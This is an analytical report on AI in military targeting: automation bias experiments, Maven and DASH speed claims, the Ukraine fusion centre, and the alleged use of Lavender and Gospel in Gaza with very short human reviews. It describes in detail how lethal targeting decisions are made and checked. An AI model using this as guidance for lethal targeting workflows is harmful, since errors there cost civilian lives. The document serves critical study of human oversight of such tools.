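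Major General Timothy McHale led the army's investigation. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* reported that he called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found flawed analysis by commanders, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. The Southeast Missourian reported that he faulted command posts for not giving the ground commander the evidence and analysis they should have. The US Air Force (2010) likewise described failures of communication and decision-making among air and ground units. Four officers received reprimands, according to AP's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths*.

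The screeners had already noticed the children, so better recognition software would not have solved this problem. More analysts might not have solved it either. Gregory describes growing alarm that night at Hurlburt Field, where the officer in charge began adding people to the team. The extra people could help the team read the video better, but their warnings still had to go through the Predator crew.

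### Reporting that AI was involved

AI adds another source of doubt for analysts to report, because readers may need to know how a model reached its result as well as how sure the analyst is. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how British analysts should report this doubt. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. In a separate exercise, 16 senior officials discussed the invented output of an AI classifier in a scenario about election security.

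The officials questioned the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they normally question other sources. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them, and wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. They would have let the AI's output start an investigation, but not justify high-stakes action alone. Their technical knowledge varied so much that the better-informed officials led the discussion and others dropped out of parts of it. The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The study also excluded operational and tactical decisions, so it is weak evidence that a commander with nine minutes left would question AI-based intelligence as closely.

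Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying technical information in stages. Analysts would start with measures such as error rates and details of the model's training data. They would reduce these to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its consistency over time, then combine those into a single rating of "statistical confidence". This rating would help them choose the probability word and write the confidence statement. Participants generally agreed that most finished reports need only mention that AI was used, since the analyst is responsible for taking the model's limits into account.

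A single rating may suit a minister reading a broad assessment, but it can hide what a commander needs to know about a target. The hypothetical detector finds 90 percent of the launchers, yet only 4 percent of its alerts are right. A commander needs the 4 percent figure to judge whether a particular vehicle is a launcher, and the 90 percent figure to judge whether any launchers remain hidden. Averaging the two into "moderate" would not help with either judgement.

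The study recommends presenting information in layers, with a plain conclusion on top and technical detail available on request, and offering short, optional expert briefings before major decisions. A briefing is hardly practical at 02:41, but layers could work if an officer could open the video and the analyst's caveats directly from the map symbol. One interviewee warned, however, that describing a tool at length could lead decision-makers to give it more weight and disregard other sources.

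Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) already puts a template around machine-produced intelligence with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, said "no human hands" took part in making these products. The template shows whether a machine only distributed the product or also interpreted the image. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

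The label usefully identifies how the agency made a product, but it does not measure accuracy. A detection from a well-tested model over open desert could carry the same label as one from an untested model over snow. The division between human and machine work is also less clear in a system like Maven. An analyst who confirms a detection after nine seconds has handled it but hardly examined it, and Whitworth did not explain how the agency would label that case. If someone copies the coordinates into a chat message, the message will not include the template unless the software adds it.

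Whitworth added that for targeting, a human may need to double-check the model. The agency still plans to use AI more widely. In May 2026 its new director, Michele Bredenkamp, announced a plan to become an "AI first organization", as Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reported. The plan also covers AI governance. As machine-made products become routine, readers will probably pay less attention to a warning that appears on most of them.

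### "Points of interest" at Wiesbaden

The Americans at the Wiesbaden fusion centre called the locations of Russian forces "points of interest" and airborne threats "tracks of interest", partly for legal reasons. Jones (2026) calls this "linguistic gymnastics" in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph. His account of the wording relies on Entous's New York Times investigation. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, separately confirmed that the centre existed and called it a "secret weapon" (Meduza, *Former top Ukrainian commander Valerii Zaluzhnyi confirms existence of joint U.S.-Ukrainian command*, 2025).

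The US government wanted to help Ukraine without becoming a party to the war, so its lawyers distinguished between supplying intelligence and taking part in decisions about what to attack. In May 2022 the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, denied that the United States took part in Ukraine's targeting decisions or provided the locations of senior Russian leaders (Handley, 2022, *Pentagon denies helping Ukraine 'target' Russian generals*). But the location of a headquarters is also the location of any general there, and according to Jones, the United States was reportedly supplying the locations of mobile headquarters, which had led to the deaths of generals.

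From May 2022 the Americans sent the Ukrainians only a target's coordinates and priority level, to keep their sources and methods from Russia. The same staff also reviewed Ukrainian target lists, advised on where to put HIMARS rocket launchers and suggested when to fire. When such a staff sends a high-priority location, it is very close to nominating a target, whatever the two governments call it. The priority level shows how much a strike would matter, not how likely the identification is to be right.

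This arrangement divided responsibility awkwardly. If a location had been wrong, the Americans could have said that they never called it a target, and the Ukrainians could have said that they relied on American intelligence whose basis they could not see. Both defences would have been partly true. A fair judgement would depend on what each side knew and could have checked.

The sinking of the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in April 2022 showed a different difficulty. According to Jones, American naval officers correctly identified the ship during a routine call with their Ukrainian counterparts, who sank it soon afterwards. The American officials were angry and alarmed because Ukraine had not told them it planned to attack. The Pentagon insisted, accurately, that Ukraine made its own battlefield decisions. As a result, no American commander had considered whether to strike the ship before American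 intelligence helped to sink it.

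## Do analysts check the machine or defer to it?

In experiments, people tend to follow a machine's advice, even when it is wrong, if they are unsure of their own answer and cannot check it. They often disregard the advice, even when it is right, if they can see the evidence for themselves. Most participants were students, cadets or members of the public, so the results apply only indirectly to experienced analysts working long night shifts.

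### Three kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. An analyst who approves a box labelled "launcher" around a timber lorry makes a commission error, while one who overlooks a real launcher because the software drew no box around it makes an omission error. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when following it would be better, for example by dismissing a correct alert because it came from software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) described this in forecasting, where people sometimes choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm.

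To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how similar people would have decided without the machine, because a wrong decision alone does not show bias. In the invented launcher example, the independent reviewer accepted 5 percent of the false alerts and the reviewer swayed by the machine accepted 20 percent, so the machine's influence accounted for only the extra 15 percentage points. Rejecting alerts can also be reasonable. When special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's early software, more than half of its detections were wrong.

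Reducing one kind of error can increase another. If a watch chief warns the shift that the detector is unreliable, analysts will probably mistake fewer lorries for launchers but also dismiss more real launchers.

### Workload, reliability and responsibility

Workload is the most obvious reason to defer. An analyst with 14 hours of alerts to review can accept a label much faster than they can compare the vehicle with last week's images. Time pressure has a similar effect, because the label is available immediately and other evidence takes time to find. But a hurried analyst does not always accept the label. Only 18 of the 418 alerts were launchers, so an analyst who just wanted to clear the queue could reject every alert and be right 96 percent of the time.

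Whether people check a machine or defer to it also depends on how reliable it has been. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People see little reason to check an aid that has always been right. Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing an algorithm make mistakes can lead people to avoid it, even when it is still the better forecaster.

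The same analyst, using the same detector, could therefore make opposite errors at two sites. At the missile depot in the earlier example, 94 percent of alerts were right, so the analyst might stop looking closely and approve the three wrong ones. In the wider search, 96 percent of alerts were wrong, so the analyst might learn to dismiss them almost automatically and miss some real launchers.

Shared responsibility may also weaken analysts' checks on the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", an often unconscious way of avoiding guilt by sharing responsibility with a machine or the chain of command. They cite Cummings's 2006 paper on the ethics of designing such systems for military use, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*.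 In a fusion centre, an analyst may approve a doubtful label because the watch chief, a lawyer and the commander will all consider the target later. Those reviewers may in turn assume that the analyst has already checked the label. This is plausible, but it has less direct evidence than the other causes, because the main targeting experiments tested people who decided alone.

### Experiments with students and the public

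One of the earliest experiments on targeting dates from the early 2000s, when the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 undergraduates for about an hour and a half, then asked them to choose a missile for a target that had just appeared. The students worked from a printed table of missiles and targets. In one of two trials, the table also had circles showing how highly a computer algorithm ranked each suitable missile. For half the students, the top recommendation was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for a piece of intelligence the students had.

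The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but not significantly more accurately. They gave fewer correct answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 percent of the time). Part of the difference may have come from the problem itself, since the students given the wrong recommendation had an extra fact to consider. Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless left recommendations out of their next prototype. Its software would find the missiles that could reach the target, and the operator would choose among them.

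*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave an answer, which participants did not know was random, and they could change their own before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

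Participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed with them in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and 67 percent of the time in the second, which had 423. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second. After the robot disagreed, these figures fell to 54 and 41 percent. The robot's answers were random and most first answers were right, so most changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants still changed their identification 65 percent of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them by text.

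These figures probably overstate how often an analyst would defer. The symbol disappeared before participants had to answer, so they could compare the robot's answer only with a fading memory, whereas an analyst can usually replay the video. Participants rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Their situation was closer to that of an analyst whose video has cut out, leaving only the machine's label. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real target identification.

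Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their features. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

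Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and slightly more often when the aircraft was harder to identify. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. But very few participants knew a lot about AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The percentages also include changes towards correct advice, so they measure reliance on AI, which is not always a mistake.

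Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the relatively junior military staff who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. The practice scores make this doubtful. With two possible answers and no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so their behaviour reveals little about people who are good at it.

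### Cadets and serving personnel

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
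|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of the rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of the rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also responded to information about the adviser's quality, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and training and 4.6 percent when it did not. The public's figures were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

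Much of what Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion in the last row of the table may come from cadets keeping answers that were already right. The cadets' percentages are shares of 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent ≈ 519). The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

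If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds with correct advice. But if their first answers were right as often as during practice, about 200 of those rounds needed no change. The cadets would then have accepted about half of the roughly 58 corrections they were offered. The share would be lower if time pressure made their first answers less accurate. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They could not test omission errors, because participants identified every aircraft themselves before receiving advice.

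Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds as if through the sight of a remote weapon. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly soldiers, carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

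Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on how often the cadets decided correctly, although the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The cadets knew that the labels might be wrong and could look at the object themselves, but they still made mistakes. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle. Correct labels could have prevented some of these mistakes, but Dobos and colleagues detected no such benefit.

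For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a much larger military sample, 2,015 Israeli personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily if they believed the information came from an intelligence officer rather than the system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

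This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to an officer's, but it does not show that they check either one carefully. If they approved 80 percent of strikes based on human intelligence and 70 percent of those based on the system, both figures could still be far too high. According to the abstract, the added detail led participants to evaluate strikes more thoughtfully, but they may simply have found it reassuring. Press reports from Gaza suggested that operators there did defer to the machine, approving targets from Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this was probably wrong.

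*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to an analyst's desk work. Thirty participants received the same 50 media articles, and some of the participants could use an AI tool. The experiment was designed to measure the tool's added value, not whether people notice its mistakes.

### The night watch

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a night shift in a fusion centre can last 12 hours, and most of what appears on the screen is irrelevant. Research on long watches grew out of a similar problem: British radar operators searching for submarines in the Second World War missed signals. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, describes experiments in which participants watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and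 reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

With automatic alerts, analysts no longer have to watch every minute of video, but those who rely on the alerts may look less carefully at everything else. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, in a computer task modelled on flying. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag.

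People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had participants look for tools in images like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In the launcher example, one object in a thousand is a launcher, compared with about one in 23 among the alerts. Launchers should therefore be easier to catch among the alerts, though they are still rare enough for a reviewer to get used to answering "no". A person searching the unflagged objects for the two missed launchers could easily overlook both.

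Reviewers working through the alert queue are inclined to reject alerts because launchers are rare, but the box and label make them more inclined to accept. Experiments that test these influences separately cannot show which will be stronger on a given night.

Fatigue makes mistakes more likely in many kinds of work. Folkard and Tucker pooled studies of industrial accidents in *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (2003) and found the risk about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Factory accidents are only a rough guide to errors of judgement. The sonar experiment by Smith and colleagues is closer to a military analyst's work. Its trained participants trusted their aid less as they went without sleep, so fatigue does not necessarily make people defer to the machine.

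A handover can also make analysts more likely to defer to the machine, because its label and score stay on the screen while any doubts the night analyst did not record are lost. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) reported that medical errors fell by 23 percent after nine hospitals introduced a structured procedure for handing over patients, which suggests that lost or garbled information had caused many of the earlier errors.

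### Do training and experience help?

Trained analysts probably defer less than students do. They are better at the task, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. The West Point results fit this, since the cadets identified more aircraft correctly in practice than the public, followed wrong advice less often, and took account of how well-tested the adviser was. People can also learn how far to trust a particular system, as most participants did within 50 trials in Li and Steyvers's experiment.

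It is less clear which part of the cadets' education made the difference. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the public on every measure of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. But when Kahn and colleagues analysed who followed wrong advice, being a West Point cadet was a significant predictor, while AI background and practice accuracy were not. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. Military training in general or the academy's selection of students may explain the result. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI tools.

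Other research is less encouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier studies in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots given accurate computer advice about ice during flight did better than pilots given none, while those given wrong advice did worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

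The cadets' result is compatible with this research, since they followed wrong advice less often than the public but still followed it sometimes. Experience probably helps more when analysts regularly find out which approved vehicles were really launchers, because they can then learn where the detector fails. Without that feedback, they may become faster and more comfortable with the software but no better at catching its mistakes. Years of work with a detector that is nearly always right could even make them less watchful.

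Knowing the enemy's equipment protects an analyst in a different way. Someone who knows a launcher's wheel spacing can reject a wrong label by looking at the picture. This knowledge helps less in checking a pattern that a language model has drawn from dozens of detections. An analyst without time to go through them would have only a general impression to set against the machine's answer, much like Holbrook's participants.

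## How much faster is targeting with AI, and how much time is left for review?

According to most published claims, AI yields two to ten times as many targets in the same period, and some claims are higher. Nearly all of them measure output, such as targets, plans or decisions per hour. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson pointed out that the US military does not disclose how long its staff spend on each decision or how many sources they use to check each target. Outsiders therefore have to infer review time from output, which is difficult.

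### What the speed claims count

The best-known staffing figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco does not define "performance" or compare the two cells' mistakes. According to C4ISRNET, the 2003 staff covered a wide area and many targets in a real war. The corps's 20 people also relied on software companies and data specialists outside the cell. The 99 percent reduction in staff is therefore an exercise result that probably overstates the real reduction.

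In a 2024 Bloomberg report, one officer gave a more modest estimate of signing off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. These figures are one person's impression, and nobody appears to have timed the work.

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope to go much further and make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Dismissing a target counts as a decision, so the figure is less alarming than 1,000 strikes an hour would be.

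On 2 March 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. CSIS writes that Maven helped and calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed, but gives no earlier figure. Israel National News reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, described the first day as "nearly double the scale", apparently meaning of the opening of the 2003 war in Iraq. If so, the number of strikes grew much less than tenfold over a campaign that had no Maven. Manson told Hendrix that the volume in Iran "doesn't have to be because of AI", and the force also had two aircraft carriers and 200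 fighters.

The first day was also exceptional. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports a Central Command total that leaves only about 250 targets for the second day, or one every six minutes. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* puts the total at more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of about 325 a day. The official totals are minimums, so these daily rates are approximate.

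The claims for language models are harder to interpret. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026), summarising Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. This may be the same claim, and "process" could cover anything from sorting detections to preparing a strike. In the statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper said that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds", but did not say which processes.

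| Figure | Kind of evidence | What it counts | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people matching more than 2,000 | Exercise | Staff in a targeting cell | None |
| 80 an hour, up from 30 | One officer's estimate | Targets one person signs off | 45 seconds, down from 2 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | Army leaders' aim | Targets chosen or dismissed | 3.6 seconds |
| 5,000 a day, up from 1,000 | Journalist's account | Targets the system can process | 17 seconds, down from 86 |
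| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Official count in combat | Targets struck | 86 seconds |
| More than 13,000 by 9 April 2026 | Official count in combat | Targets struck | About 4½ minutes |

None of these figures comes from a vendor, although several come from people with a programme or a campaign to defend.

### Why the averages are not review times

A strike every 86 seconds does not mean that somebody reviewed each target for 86 seconds, because many people can review different targets at once. The number of targets under review at any moment equals the rate at which targets pass through multiplied by the time each review takes. If a command handles 1,000 targets a day and gives each one two hours of one person's attention, it needs:

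(1,000 ÷ 24) × 2 ≈ 83 reviewers working at any moment

Each target could get about 29 minutes of review with 20 reviewers but only 86 seconds with one, so the strike rate alone is almost no guide to the quality of review.

Parallel work does not help when one person must review every target. If one commander had to approve all 1,000 strikes as they happened, the average really would be 86 seconds each, without allowing for meals or sleep. The estimate of 80 targets an hour does describe a single officer. Even then, analysts have presumably examined each target earlier, and the officer can spend longer on some than on others. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each of 70 easy cases has three minutes and 40 seconds for each of the other ten. The danger is that a wrong identification may look like an easy case and get only 20 seconds of review.

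Preparation further weakens the link between strike rate and review time. Caine said the opening attack resulted from months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning, and mentioned "hundreds of pre-planned targets". A staff could review ten targets a day for 100 days and strike all 1,000 in one morning. Even routine air operations allow some time for review, because the established cycle for planning a day's sorties takes 72 hours, according to CSET's 2026 study of decision-support systems. The study suggests that AI would allow the military to revisit that timeline. A shorter cycle would make plans more current but leave less time to notice errors.

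For a target that staff prepared long ago, the most important late check is whether the information is still true, because civilians may have moved in since. This check may need only a recent image and a few minutes, but someone has to do it for every target on the list.

Staff cannot get the same head start on a mobile launcher, because they cannot identify a particular vehicle before it appears. The totals for Iran do not separate deliberate from dynamic targets, so nobody can use them to calculate how long reviewers had for the dynamic ones.

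### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most direct comparisons of people working with and without AI come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). These experiments bring battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces, together with software teams in Las Vegas. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reported that the first took place in April 2025. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in that experiment without adding mistakes.

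The second, in July 2025, tested how to match weapons to targets that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in speed. But Claude said not all of the AI's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a reviewer would need more expertise to catch them than to catch an absurd plan.

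The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives a more favourable account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also contained errors. The Department of War also describes one case in which 70 percent of an algorithm's recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90 percent.

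Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reviewing them at the same pace would have 0.6 seconds for each. If 70 percent were valid, 1,800 would be wrong, and the reviewer would not know which. In practice a commander would look at only a few for each problem, so the usefulness of the other 290 or so depends on how well the software ranks them.

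In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on unfamiliar problems such as protecting a disabled ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent. Seven teams took part, but the Air Force published a viability figure only for the best.

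Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot some of the contents, while the software retained them. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up all the data and converted the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. Generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund did not consider any of the tools ready for operations.

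The simulation in the third experiment also could not fully include weather, so people introduced weather effects by hand. Weather had caused the kind of subtle error that Claude described in the second experiment, so the 97 percent figure comes from a test that largely left out a known weakness.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions: identifying possible objects of interest, matching forces to them, and generating plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six. Analysis of the data was still under way. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of the next experiment, Henley, again claims faster decisions but gives no figures for speed or viability.

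These experiments are good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people can, but weak evidence about fusion centres, where the main question is whether the vehicle is a launcher. A plan can count as tactically valid because it uses the best aircraft, route and weapon, even if the target is actually a timber lorry.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed allegations about short reviews concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel, which searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and other possible targets and recommends them to an analyst. Journalists have described another system, Lavender, as a database that uses AI to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

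Israel built the Gospel partly for speed, because its air force had run out of targets in earlier rounds of fighting in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that analysts had once produced 50 targets in Gaza a year, while the new system generated 100 a day in the war of May 2021. The gain may have been smaller. NPR reported that about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel, or about 18 a day over 11 days, although the system may have generated many targets that Israel did not strike.

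A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the system's training data had examples of targets but none of non-targets, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they rejected. A system trained this way has little chance to learn from cases in which analysts correctly rejected a target. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected this.

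Yuval Abraham's investigation *'Lavender'* (2024), for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the AI system Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men. The military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it about 90 percent accurate. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said the reviewer often checked only that the target was a man.

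If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the men on it did not belong there. Abraham reported that the system could confuse militants with police officers, relatives, or people who shared an operative's name. A check that the target was male would miss nearly all of these mistakes. Another 20 seconds on the same check would have achieved little, so what reviewers checked mattered at least as much as how long they took.

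The software also did not limit reviews to 20 seconds. At 20 seconds per name, 20 people could review all 37,000 names in about ten hours. At two minutes each they would need five 12-hour shifts, and at an hour each about 150. Hour-long reviews would take a lot of staff time, but an army could assign more reviewers or accept a shorter list. The Guardian, which received the testimony from Abraham, reported that commanders wanted more targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that a process that once involved discussion and a legal adviser's approval became much faster. One source defended this for junior militants, saying "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence".

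The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and said the system described in the reports is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

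The two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender is, but less directly on how people used it, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A directive can require an independent examination without setting a minimum time, and an analyst under pressure can treat a glance as one. The military gave no review times or error rates in its reply that would settle the matter. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer's account of one phase of the war and is not a measured average. The experiment with 2,015 Israeli personnel found aversion to algorithms, which is a reason to doubt that every analyst deferred to Lavender.

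Later reporting supports part of the officers' account. Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in *Israel built an ‘AI factory’ for war. It unleashed it in Gaza* (Washington Post, 2024) that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Her sources were also unnamed. If they are right, the military had a checking procedure, as it said, but weakened it when demand for targets rose.

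Internal documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe an earlier stage of the process, in which software aboard Israeli drones detects and classifies targets, then determines whether to send the information to command centres, aircrews or ground forces. Even an analyst with plenty of time can review only what such software passes on.

### Better checking or more targets

AI could give analysts more time for careful review by reducing the time they spend gathering data. If Cukor's estimate is even roughly right and gathering data took 97 percent of their time, an analyst on a 12-hour shift had only about 22 minutes for analysis. Halving the gathering time would leave more than six hours. CSIS similarly argues that Maven lets analysts concentrate where their attention matters most. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in the latest DASH experiment, said that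 a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's "cognitive resources".

Whether faster processing improves checking depends on how many targets the command then asks for. If it still asks for 30 an hour, an officer who needs 45 seconds for work that used to take two minutes can spend the other 75 seconds on each target comparing it with older images or looking for a second source. If it asks for 80 an hour, the officer has no extra time.

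The measures officials have chosen point towards the second option. The Army set its goal in decisions per hour, Sochia described the benefit as additional taskings, and Ohlund welcomed the chance to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously" (run several sequences from detection to strike at once). The published results include no reports that reviewers consulted more sources or caught more errors because they had more time. GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an artillery targeter, apparently the officer who gave the estimate of 80 an hour. The targeter was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Manson concluded that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding.

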